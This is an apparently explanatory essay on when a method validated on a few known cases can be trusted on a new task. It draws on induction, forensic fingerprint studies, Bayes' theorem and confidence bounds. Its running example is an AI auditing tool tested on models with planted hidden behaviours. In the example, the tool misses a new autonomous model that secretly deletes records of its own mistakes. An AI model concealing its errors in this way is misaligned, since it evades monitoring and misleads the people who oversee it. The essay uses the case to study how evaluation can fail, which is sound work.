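# Trusting an evaluation method on new tasks after validating it on a few cases

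## The inference from a few checked cases to a new task

Validating a method means trying it on cases whose answers are already known before relying on it where they are not. Laboratories validate instruments this way, hospitals validate diagnostic tests, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models validate the tests they run on those models. They infer that because the method gave right answers where people could check, it will probably give a right answer on the next case, where they cannot. This inference is often reasonable, but it depends on several assumptions that people seldom write down, and a method can pass every check while one of them is false.

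The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how an experimenter might argue that a spectrum from a new type of spectrometer, an instrument that sorts light by wavelength, is correct. She first tests the instrument on hydrogen, whose light has a pattern of lines well known to physicists, the Balmer series. If the instrument reproduces the series, she has more reason to think it works, and so to believe its results for a substance nobody has measured. If it does not, she has good reason to doubt all its other results. The entry lists this check, called calibration, among several strategies that give good reasons to believe a result, and adds that no single strategy or fixed combination of them guarantees that the result is correct.

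Suppose a company has an auditing tool, a program that questions an AI model at length and then reports whether a hidden unwanted behaviour is "present" or "absent". To test the tool, the company's testers train five small models to misbehave in ways they choose. For example, one model gives wrong drug doses to users who mention a certain city, and another recommends one brand of software whatever the user needs. (Researchers run real experiments of this kind and call such models "model organisms".) The tool finds the planted behaviour in all five. The company then uses it on a new model that can work alone on a computer for hours, opening files and running programs, whereas the test models could only answer questions. The tool reports "absent".

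The tool is an *evaluation method*, a repeatable procedure that gives a verdict or score about a system. Suites of test questions and models that grade other models' answers are also evaluation methods. Each use of the method on one system or task is an *application* and yields one result, so the company has made six applications. Five of them were on *validation cases*, where the testers checked whether the method would find an answer they already knew. The answer they took as correct is the *reference answer*, though it may be wrong. The *new task* is the task or capability to which the company applies the method after validation, where it has no right answer to compare with. A wrong verdict there is either a *miss* ("absent" when the behaviour is present) or a *false alarm* ("present" when the behaviour is absent). All five test models had a planted behaviour, so the validation could reveal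 misses but not false alarms.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the company's reasoning goes like this:

1. The method gave the right verdict in the validation cases.
2. An unreliable method would probably not have done so.
3. The testers knew the right verdicts independently of the method.
4. The new task resembles the validation cases in whatever the method's accuracy depends on.
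5. The company applies the method now as it did in validation, and nothing particular speaks against this verdict.

So the verdict on the new task is probably right.

Premises 1 to 3 support an intermediate claim, that the tool is reliable on models like the five. The philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, treats a source of beliefs as reliable if it tends to produce true ones in the sorts of situations in which it normally functions. A track record under normal conditions is strong evidence of that tendency but is not the tendency itself, and a reliable source need not produce true beliefs in every conceivable situation. The company's five successes are such a track record. We need premise 4 to extend this evidence to a model that works alone for hours.

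Even if all five premises are true, the verdict can be wrong. A tool that is right about nine models in ten is wrong about one, and the new model may be that one even if nobody has made a mistake. The argument is inductive because its conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain, so they make it probable at best. Adding the premise that the tool is right about every model that resembles the five would make the argument deductive. John Stuart Mill pointed out in his *System of Logic* that any induction can be turned into a syllogism this way, but that the added premise is not self-evident and is false in every unwarranted generalisation. The company would still have to justify that premise, which is the original problem.

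### Hume's problem, and what remains after it

Philosophers have long disputed whether any inference of this type is justified. David Hume gave the classic statement of the problem in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*. Bread has nourished people in the past, so they expect the next loaf that looks the same to nourish them too. Hume asks what argument leads from the past cases to the next one. It cannot be a demonstration, as in geometry, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes course, or that something looks like snow and tastes of salt. Nor can it be an argument from experience, because every such argument already supposes that the future will resemble the past, which is "the very point in question". Hume accepted that people reason this way and would be mad to stop, but he denied that an argument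 underlies the habit. Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sorts philosophers' replies. Some look for a demonstration that the conclusion is at least probable, some defend an argument from experience, some deny that an inference needs such an argument to be justified, and some accept the sceptical result.

Even if one of the replies succeeds, or the company ignores the problem, as Hume said he did when he had to act, the company is no better placed to judge its tool. It may be entitled to expect like results from like cases, but it still has to work out which cases are alike. Mill illustrated the difficulty by comparing how much evidence different generalizations need. When a chemist announces the properties of a new substance, other chemists who trust his accuracy accept them for all samples after a single experiment. Yet all the black crows anyone has ever seen would not outweigh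 one credible witness who said he had caught a grey crow in some unexplored region. Mill was confident that a result found once will recur in every case of the right sort, but he thought the difficulty lay in identifying that sort.

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The bismuth inference is so secure that chemistry textbooks make it from a few measurements, while the wax inference is hardly worth making. This is because samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton doesn't think a general principle that nature is uniform could justify such inferences. The world is uniform only in some respects, so a principle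 that doesn't name them is too vague to support any particular inference, and one that does is no longer universal. He concludes that every induction is justified by facts about its own subject matter. This conclusion is disputed. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, examines a challenge from Richard Dawid, who adapts one of Norton's own thought experiments to produce inductions that seem reasonable with no local fact to support them. The company has a problem whichever side is right, because the form of the argument and the number of successes don't distinguish the bismuth inference from the wax one, and "AI model with a hidden behaviour" may well be a generic name like "wax".

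Probability theory does not justify this inference either. Henderson works through the standard model, in which someone draws balls from an urn that holds white and black ones in an unknown proportion, putting each ball back before the next draw. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, then after *n* white balls in *N* draws the probability that the next ball is white is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. Five successes out of five would give 6/7, about 86 per cent. But the rule assumes that the next ball comes from the same urn. This depends on an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability. In the company's case the order was not arbitrary. The testers began with models that they could build and whose faults they knew, and the new model came last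 because it can do something the others could not. The figure of 6/7 therefore applies only to a sixth model of the old kind.

General trust in induction doesn't settle the rest of the argument either. The company still has to establish separately whether its testers recorded their scores correctly, whether a bad tool would have failed, where the reference answers came from, and how carefully somebody ran the tool this morning.

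### One false premise at a time

Premise 1 can be false even if nobody lied and the other premises are all true. For example, the tool might have crashed on two of the five models, and the script that added up the scores might have counted an empty output as "present". The record would then show five correct verdicts when there were only three, and the company would be reasoning from a result that never happened. A tester who reads the logs will find this error in an afternoon, but the errors that follow are harder to find.

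Premise 2 can fail although every score is correct. Imagine that the company's engineers wrote forty versions of the tool, none of them any better than tossing a coin, and kept a version that got all five models right. One coin-tossing version has a chance of 1 in 32 of doing that. With forty independent versions the chance that at least one manages it is about 72 per cent. The surviving tool has a perfect record, which it would probably have had anyway, and its verdict on the new model is worth as much as another toss. Mill had stated the general condition: before anyone concludes from the absence of counterexamples, they need reason to believe that if there were any, they would have known of them. Norton reports a modern relative of this idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it. His own example is a dead lamp.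 Replacing the bulb is a good test of whether the bulb had burnt out, since a new bulb is very unlikely to cure any other defect. (Even without the forty versions, five successes set only a loose limit on a tool's error rate.)

Premise 3 can fail even if all the verdicts were right. Training a model to misbehave does not always work. Suppose that the testers, unsure whether it had worked, ran the auditing tool on each model and recorded its verdict as the reference answer. When they later validated the tool against those answers, it gave the same verdicts in all five cases. If the behaviours happened to be present, premise 1 is true, but the company has no reason to believe it. Alston describes the same problem for the senses. Someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and another person looks to confirm it, so eyesight is trusted in collecting the evidence for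 eyesight. This argument is circular because accepting its premises depends on trusting sight, although it avoids the cruder circularity of including the reliability of sight among those premises.

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that experimental science is prone to the same problem. As Perovic (2017) summarizes it in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, scientists judge an instrument good because it produces good results, and judge the results good because the instrument produced them. Collins holds that calibration alone cannot break this circle, and that an agreement from outside the experimental procedures does. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replies that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anyone interprets them. On this point the company is better off than Alston's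 birdwatcher, whose access to the goldfinch always depends at some stage on somebody's senses, because the testers can mention the city, ask about a dose and read the answer.

Premise 4 fails even though the tool works as well as it did before and its five earlier verdicts are still correct. The new model answers questions impeccably, but several hours into a long job it deletes the records of its own mistakes. Nothing in its answers reveals this, and the tool only asks questions, so it reports "absent". Similarly, Europeans who believed that all swans were white were right about the swans they had seen. Mill asks why they should still have found a black swan easier to believe in than a race of men with their heads beneath their shoulders, when they had seen neither. He answers that people know from wider experience of animals that colour varies more than the general plan of the body. Premise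 4 needs similar support from knowledge of what varies and what stays fixed between the old cases and the new, and five successes on question-answering models don't provide it.

Physicists meet this problem when they calibrate an apparatus with a surrogate signal, a known signal that stands in for the one they are looking for. Collins based much of his argument on early attempts to detect gravity waves. Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, replies that those attempts were not typical of physics experiments, and he compares them with other experiments on whether the surrogate was adequate. If he is right, the problem is less serious for ordinary instruments such as spectrometers. But the company's five small models are surrogates too, and testing for an unusual new capability is more like those early searches for gravity waves than like checking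 the lines of hydrogen.

Premise 5 concerns the particular run of the tool on a new model, and it can fail in two ways. First, the team may not follow the procedure it validated. In validation, the team used the tool to ask each model two thousand questions. If it is short of time before a release and stops after fifty, premises 1 to 4 are still true, but they describe a procedure the team did not carry out. Second, even if the team asks all two thousand questions, it may have direct evidence against the result. For example, the tool may indicate that the new model does not delete records when an engineer has watched it delete one and saved the log. The tool's five successes in validation are still a reason to trust it in general, but they are a poor reason to disbelieve the log.

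## A method's reliability and the correctness of a single result

A method's reliability is different from the correctness of a single result. The company's auditing tool may be reliable and still be wrong about the new model, or unreliable and right about it. People easily confuse reliability with correctness because they usually judge a method by its results, but establishing each requires different evidence. For example, a court may know how often fingerprint examiners err without knowing whether a particular examiner was wrong about a particular print.

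### Reliability as a tendency

Alston defines reliability as a tendency to give true answers in normal conditions, which covers the beliefs a source would produce as well as those it has produced. On this definition, a method's reliability can differ from its past score. A new thermometer has no score, yet it would show the right temperature if somebody used it. The coin-tossing tool kept from forty versions had a perfect score but no tendency to be right. Alston also accepts less direct evidence than a track record when a source has seldom operated, or has operated only in abnormal conditions. For the thermometer, this evidence might be knowledge of how liquids expand with heat. The company has no comparable theory of why its questions should reveal a hidden behaviour, so it depends much more on the score.

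The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* proposed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer had no other reliable process available that would have made them drop it. Clear vision and good memory are examples of reliable processes. A belief based on careful observation can be justified even if it is false, whereas a lucky guess is not justified because guessing is unreliable.

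Goldman doesn't require believers to know that their process is reliable, and critics think this asks too little. Laurence BonJour imagined a man with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no reason to think he has it. One day the man finds himself believing that the president is in New York. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, but it seems irrational of him to hold it. A company whose untested tool happens to be excellent is in a similar position, since it cannot give anyone a reason to trust the tool. (The theory must also settle how narrowly to describe a process, which becomes a serious difficulty when the method meets a new kind of case.)

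Alston mentions a different view, that people are justified in a belief if they violate no intellectual obligation by holding it. On this view, someone who observes things in abnormal conditions, with no way of knowing it, could be justified despite using an unreliable process. The company's testers may be blameless in this sense if they did everything anyone could ask of them, but that is no reason to expect their verdict to be right.

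### Right answers from bad methods and wrong answers from good ones

Reliable and unreliable methods can both give right and wrong results, so someone who sees only a result can't tell whether it is correct or whether the method is reliable. A stopped clock that shows ten past four is wrong at seven o'clock, but someone who looks at it at exactly ten past four gets the right time by luck. A reliable blood test might still give a wrong result for about one patient in 100, even when the laboratory follows every step. This can happen when the patient's blood contains a substance that resembles the one the test detects.

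One correct result is weak evidence of reliability because bad methods often give correct results too. Suppose the company's engineers think a new tool is equally likely to be right 95 per cent of the time or 50 per cent of the time, no better than a coin flip. They try it on one model whose answer they know, and it is right. The probability that they have the 95 per cent tool rises from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 66 per cent.

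If the tool is wrong instead, the probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. One error in a first trial is therefore much stronger evidence than one success. It still does not refute the claim that the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, because such a tool has a better than 99 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 100 independent applications. If the engineers keep testing and get 19 right verdicts and one wrong one, the good tool is about 20,000 times more likely than the coin to produce that record.

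A single error refutes the claim that a method never errs. Fingerprint examiners used to make this claim in a form that no error could refute. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), recounts that examiners commonly testified that their method always produced the correct conclusion when applied correctly. On this view, any error was the examiner's, and the method's own error rate was zero. But fingerprint comparison depends heavily on the examiner's judgment, and PCAST points out that without an objective rule for declaring a match, nobody can separate the examiner's failures from the method's. The error rate that matters to a defendant includes both.

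### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity in methods for deciding whether a trace, such as a fingerprint, bullet or hair, came from a particular source. A method has *foundational validity* if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Repeatable means that the same examiner tends to get the same result again, and reproducible means that different examiners tend to get the same result. A method can have both of these properties and still give wrong results, so studies must also show that it is accurate. *Validity as applied* means that an examiner has applied the method reliably in practice.

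PCAST meant the two terms to match two requirements in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Rule 702(c) requires the testimony to come from reliable principles and methods, and Rule 702(d) requires the expert to have applied them reliably to the facts of the case. To meet the scientific standard for validity as applied, examiners must have shown in tests that they can use the method accurately, and their notes must let others check what they did in the case. They must also show that the samples in the validation studies are relevant to the case, and must not claim more certainty than those studies support. Neither kind of validity guarantees that a result is correct.

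PCAST requires "black-box" studies to establish the foundational validity of a method that rests on judgment. In these studies, many examiners work on many samples whose source the researchers know. The samples should resemble those in real cases, the examiners should have no information about the answers, and the researchers should fix their analysis in advance. The people running the study should have no stake in its outcome, and separate groups should reach similar conclusions.

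Ordinary casework cannot replace such studies, because examiners seldom learn the right answer. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the bureau's error rate was one in 11 million. The FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. PCAST objects that this calculation assumes the FBI knew of every mistake it had made.

### What the fingerprint studies found

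A latent print is the mark, often smudged or incomplete, that a finger leaves on an object. An examiner compares it with a clear print from a known person and decides whether the same finger made both. PCAST found only two properly designed studies of how often examiners get this right.

FBI scientists and their collaborators published one of the two studies in 2011. They gave 169 examiners 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. To make the pairs from different people difficult, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close matches. Examiners reached a firm conclusion on such pairs 3,628 times and wrongly declared an identification 6 times, or once in 604. The Miami-Dade police completed the other study in 2014, which had 42 false identifications in 995 firm conclusions, or about one in 24. PCAST advised giving juries upper bounds rather than these estimates, because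 a study of limited size may contain unusually few errors by luck. The bounds are 1 in 306 for the FBI study and 1 in 18 for Miami-Dade.

PCAST left inconclusive answers out of these rates because the fingerprint evidence that prosecutors bring to court usually rests on a firm conclusion. To illustrate, it gives the extreme case of examiners who make 1,000 comparisons and produce 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false identifications and no correct conclusions. They would have erred in only 1 per cent of comparisons, even though every identification they reported was false.

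The rate in Miami-Dade was about 25 times the FBI's, even though the task should have been easier because the Miami-Dade researchers had not searched for close matches. Clerical errors may account for most of the difference. Examiners seemed to have made them in 35 of the 42 false identifications, though the researchers could not be certain. Without those 35, the estimate falls to 1 in 137 and the upper bound to 1 in 73. PCAST considered it improper to remove errors after seeing the results. If an examiner judged a print correctly but ticked the wrong box in a real case, the court would still receive the wrong answer.

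In a follow-up about seven months later, the FBI researchers retested 75 of the examiners on some of the same pairs of prints. The retest included four of the earlier false identifications, each given to the examiner who had made it. No examiner repeated the error, even though the method and the prints were the same.

PCAST concluded that latent fingerprint analysis is foundationally valid, but that its rate of false identifications is probably higher than many jurors expect. In one experiment, mock jurors estimated the rate at about 1 in 5.5 million. The true rate in casework might be higher than the studies found, because the examiners in them knew they were being tested. For validity as applied, PCAST asked examiners to take rigorous proficiency tests and report their results. It also asked them to disclose whether they recorded the latent print's features before looking at the suspect's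 print, and what else they knew about the case, and to check that the latent print is similar in quality to those in the studies.

The Justice Department doubted that the Miami-Dade rate applied to the FBI's own laboratory, where a second examiner checks identifications. It proposed multiplying the two examiners' error rates. If each errs once in 24 cases, both would err on the same case only once in 576. PCAST replied that this assumes the errors are independent, but a print difficult enough to mislead one examiner may also mislead the next. It agreed that a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's answer would probably reduce errors, but nobody had measured by how much.

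### The objections and PCAST's reply

On the day PCAST released its report, the Justice Department said the report left out many published studies that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria, and that this discredited it as a thorough evaluation. The FBI also suggested that PCAST had missed relevant work. PCAST then asked the department and others to identify the missing studies. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that 26 parties responded and cited more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. The Justice Department told PCAST in late December 2016 that it had no additional studies to offer, and PCAST did not change its conclusions.

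Many forensic organisations made a more basic objection, that training, experience and professional standards could establish a method's validity without tests of its accuracy in an appropriate setting. One committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often treat patients based on experience. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and may follow a hunch, whereas the law requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods. It added that no respondent had identified another way to validate a method based on judgment. PCAST seems right, because experience can improve an examiner's accuracy only if the examiner finds out which answers were wrong, and that rarely happens in casework.

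PCAST's detailed criteria are easier to dispute. In 2021 the Justice Department called them too narrow and argued that validation does not always need black-box studies. PCAST itself didn't apply all its criteria strictly. It wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run validation studies, yet its favourable finding on fingerprints rests largely on a study that the FBI ran on its own discipline. Benjamin Kaminar, writing for the Texas District and County Attorneys Association, objected that PCAST had invented the concept of "foundational validity". He also thought PCAST was trying to set thresholds for admitting evidence while claiming to leave that decision to the courts. PCAST had said it was giving scientific guidance and took no position on the law.

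The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* gives US federal judges newer guidance on the dispute. Its chapter on comparison methods, the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), keeps PCAST's distinction but calls the two parts foundational reliability and reliability as applied. It reports the criticisms of PCAST without formally deciding between the sides. But it casts doubt on one of the alternatives to validation studies, which is to rely on a second examiner's agreement with the first. Such agreement would presumably show mostly that the method is repeatable, and both examiners may be wrong.

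The guide separates the examiner's qualifications from both kinds of reliability. Fingerprint comparison may be a reliable method and the examiner may be well qualified, but if the latent print is more smudged than any in the studies, the method's accuracy on such prints may never have been measured. The same problem can arise when an expert uses a method to answer a different question. For example, a method for deciding whether two notes have the same author may not be valid for deciding whether someone made a note look like a forgery. Under Rule 702, as amended in 2023, whoever offers the testimony must show that the expert more likely than not applied the method reliably. Judges must decide this before the jury hears the evidence, and cannot leave it to the jury as a question of how much weight the evidence deserves.

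### From the general rate to the single case

In 2023, Nicholas Scurich, David Faigman and Thomas Albright proposed four guidelines for judging forensic comparison methods. One is that there should be a valid way to reason from group data to a statement about an individual case. An error rate describes a group of cases, so a court or company needs such reasoning to apply it to a single case.

Some forensic practitioners have concluded that they do not need to report error rates in court because nobody can know the rate for the specific case. PCAST replied that doctors report the error rates of medical tests even though those rates may not perfectly fit a particular patient. The general rate is a starting point for estimating the probability that a given result is wrong, but the two may differ.

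Suppose the company has now tested its tool on many more models. The tool reports "present" for 95 per cent of the models that have a hidden behaviour (its *sensitivity*) and "absent" for 95 per cent of those that do not (its *specificity*). The chance that a verdict of "present" is right also depends on how many of the models it examines have a hidden behaviour. If half do, the chance is 95 per cent. Out of 10,000 models, 5,000 then have a hidden behaviour, and the tool reports "present" for 4,750 of them. It also wrongly reports "present" for 250 of the other 5,000, so 4,750 of its 5,000 "present" verdicts are right.

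Now suppose that only 1 per cent of the models have a hidden behaviour. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have one, and the tool finds 95 of them. It also raises false alarms about 495 of the 9,900 models that have none. It reports "present" 590 times and is right 95 times, or about 16 per cent of the time. The tool is as reliable as before and still gives the right verdict for 95 per cent of all the models. Most of its "present" verdicts are wrong because models without a hidden behaviour are so common that false alarms about 5 per cent of them outnumber the real cases.

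In general, if *p* is the share of models with the behaviour (the prevalence, or base rate), *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the probability that a verdict of "present" is right is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, and it is simpler with odds. The tool is 19 times as likely to report "present" when a behaviour is there as when it is not (0.95 divided by 0.05), so a "present" verdict multiplies the odds that the behaviour is there by 19. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, which is again a probability of about 16 per cent.

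The company's actual verdict was "absent", and the effect is reversed for this verdict, which becomes less reliable as the hidden behaviour becomes more common. If 1 per cent of models have a hidden behaviour, the tool is wrong in only 5 of its 9,410 "absent" verdicts. If 90 per cent have one, it misses 450 and correctly clears 950, so nearly a third of its "absent" verdicts are wrong. A company with strong reasons to suspect its model should therefore trust "absent" less than a company with no such reasons. The calculation also depends on how common the behaviour is, which nobody has measured for models that work alone for hours.

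The same is true of fingerprints. In the FBI study, examiners recognised 92.5 per cent of the pairs that came from the same finger and wrongly matched about one in 604 of the pairs from different fingers. At those rates, an identification is about 560 times as probable if the suspect left the print as if someone else did. If the other evidence gives a one in a thousand chance that the suspect left it, an identification raises the probability to about 36 per cent. A juror who hears "one error in 604 cases" may well think it is above 99 per cent.

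This mistake confuses the probability of a match if the suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent if there is a match. The National Academies illustrate it with blood groups. Police find A-positive blood at a crime scene, and the suspect has A-positive blood, like 30 per cent of the population. An innocent person chosen at random has a 30 per cent chance of matching. But in a city of a million people about 300,000 match, so if the match is the only evidence, the suspect is almost certainly innocent.

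### Evidence that defeats a particular result

The general rate and the prevalence leave out what people know about this particular case. Philosophers call evidence that removes the support for a belief a *defeater*, and usually follow John Pollock in distinguishing two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the method's result does not support the conclusion here, although the conclusion may still be true. Goldman's theory accounts for similar evidence by requiring that no other available process would have made the believer drop the belief.

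The log of the new model deleting a record is strong evidence against the tool's verdict of "absent". If half of comparable models have a hidden behaviour, the odds that this one has it are 1 to 19 after the verdict, a probability of 5 per cent. If such a log is 200 times as probable from a model with the behaviour as from one without it, the odds rise to 200 to 19, a probability of about 91 per cent. This assumes that the log and the verdict are independent once we know whether the model has the behaviour. The company can still consider the tool as reliable as before, because a tool with 95 per cent sensitivity misses one in 20 models that have the behaviour.

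If the team cut a run short at fifty questions, the figure of 95 per cent no longer applies, although stopping early is no evidence that the model deletes records. The early stop is therefore an undercutting defeater. DNA analysis can fail similarly. Two people are extremely unlikely to share a full DNA profile by chance, but PCAST notes that human and technical failures may be hundreds of times more common than chance matches. If a laboratory has mixed up two tubes, the rarity of the profile is no reason to connect the suspect with the crime.

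A result from a reliable-looking method can be called into doubt when a second reliable-looking method disagrees with it. In a murder case in upstate New York, two computer programs for interpreting mixed DNA disagreed about whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA. PCAST puts the supposed trace at about 1 per cent of the sample. The published tests supported such programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest had contributed at least 20 per cent. The disagreement was a reason to distrust both results until someone could explain it, and the small size of the trace was another. The judge excluded the evidence.

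The FBI had both kinds of defeater in 2004, when it was helping to investigate the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid. One of its examiners declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. The Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, which was a reason to doubt it. The way the FBI's examiners had worked was a reason to discount their certainty. As PCAST recounts, the first examiner marked seven points on the latent print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print more closely. The examiners also began to see features in the latent print that were not there. The identification was wrong, and the authorities had detained Mayfield because of it. In a later study by FBI scientists, examiners also changed the features they had marked in more than 90 per cent of identifications after seeing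 the other print.

An apparent reason to withdraw a result can also be false. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match in a real case five years earlier. They led the examiners to believe that these were the prints the FBI had mistakenly matched in the Mayfield case, and told them to ignore this. Four of the five no longer judged their pair to match. The FBI's mistake would have been an excellent reason to withdraw the earlier results if the prints had come from that case, but the prints came from other cases. The company should therefore check its log as carefully as it checks its tool, starting with whether the log came from this model.

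## How much a few successes show about the error rate

A company would have to try its tool on a great many models to learn that the tool's sensitivity was 95 per cent, the figure used in the earlier calculations. The company has only five successes, so the tool's observed miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate may be much higher. A tool that misses one behaviour in ten would get through five models without a miss 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and a tool that misses one in five would do so 33 per cent of the time.

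### The highest error rate that fits a clean record

Suppose a method has probability *p* of giving a wrong verdict on any one case, and that the cases are independent, so an error on one makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The method is right about one case with probability 1 − *p*, and about all *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians find the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5 per cent, and regard any higher error rate as implausible given the record. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

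*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate after *n* cases without an error.

| Cases, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Rule of three (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

After five successes the bound is 45 per cent, which only just excludes a tool that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Three successes do not exclude such a tool, since coin tosses would give three right answers one time in eight. To claim a miss rate below 5 per cent, the company would need 59 test models with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

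The "95 per cent" means that someone who calculates a bound this way every time they validate a method will get one at or above the true error rate at least 95 per cent of the time. The probability that this particular tool misses fewer than 45 per cent of behaviours may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the company knew before the test. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the error rate, and a small test gives a high bound even for an excellent tool. The 45 per cent covers only misses, since the test on five models could not reveal false alarms.

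The last column of the table uses a shortcut from *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If none of *n* patients has suffered some harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is at most 3/*n*. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation above gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

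Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to their fellow surgeons, who were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They applied it to well-known reports on removing the appendix or gall bladder, none of which mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% in one report to 12% in another. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendicitis on the basis of a single such study.

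The rule of three is a poor approximation for very small samples. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 cases, though at 20 it still gives 15 per cent where the exact bound is 14. At three cases it gives 100 per cent, which rules nothing out, and at two it gives an impossible 150 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also notes that the rule has no equally simple form once the method has made an error. With five models, one miss raises the exact bound from 45 to 66 per cent.

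The same paper warns that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If the company also tested five clean models and the tool raised no false alarms, its bound on each kind of error would be 45 per cent. A tool with both error rates at 45 per cent would pass all ten tests only one time in 400, so assuming both at once is far more pessimistic than "95 per cent" suggests. Software can add to the confusion by reporting two-sided intervals. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard two-sided 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so when there are no errors its upper limit is a 97.5 per cent bound. After five successes, that limit is 52 per cent instead of 45.

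### What the company believed beforehand

The confidence bound uses only the record. A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each error rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Laplace's rule, which gives 6/7, uses a uniform prior, meaning that every error rate is equally plausible at the start. This has the same effect as adding one correct verdict and one error to the company's record.

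Other priors in the same family (the beta distributions) also amount to imaginary earlier cases. If the prior is worth *a* errors and *b* correct verdicts, then after *n* real cases without an error the probability that the next verdict is wrong is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The answer after five successes depends heavily on *a* and *b*:

| Prior, as imaginary earlier cases | Probability that the next verdict is right | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
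|---|---|---|
| 1 error, 1 correct (uniform, Laplace's rule) | 86% | 39% |
| ½ error, ½ correct (the Jeffreys prior) | 92% | 31% |
| 1 error, 19 correct (an optimist) | 96% | 12% |
| 10 errors, 10 correct (a sceptic who expects a coin toss) | 60% | 56% |

The first two priors are both standard choices for assuming as little as possible, yet they disagree. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that such disagreement is typical when nobody has yet seen the event. If *a* and *b* are equal and approach zero, so does the upper bound. After ten clean cases, supposedly neutral priors give bounds from almost zero to 24 per cent. The analyst can't avoid a judgment by choosing a neutral prior, so Winkler and colleagues recommend one that reflects what people know.

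Winkler and colleagues give the example of a dye that radiologists inject to make organs visible. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the new dye's risk, twelve times the old dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior whose average is the old dye's risk, with a 95 per cent chance that the new dye's risk is less than five times the old dye's. After the 167 patients, their upper bound is 0.11 per cent, and the probability that the next patient has a reaction is 0.022 per cent.

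That last figure is about a seventh of the old dye's risk, which is a large improvement to infer from 167 patients. With the old dye, a run of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78 per cent of the time. Most of the optimism came from the prior. The distribution they fitted to their two judgments gives about an 80 per cent chance that the new dye's risk is below 1 in 10,000, before anyone has received it. A radiologist could accept both judgments and still be surprised by that figure, so working out what a prior implies about other quantities is worthwhile before using it.

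A strong prior is legitimate when the company could show a sceptic the evidence for it. If an earlier version of the tool, working the same way, had missed one behaviour in 20 similar test models, the optimist's prior in the table would summarise that record fairly. The company should also fix the prior before seeing the five results, and report what a less favourable one would give. Confidence in the engineers who built the tool is a weaker basis, unless someone has checked how often such confidence turned out to be right. A strong prior based on past cases also assumes that the new case is like them. The prior for the dye depended on the new dye being similar to the old one, and the company's would depend on the two versions of the tool being similar.

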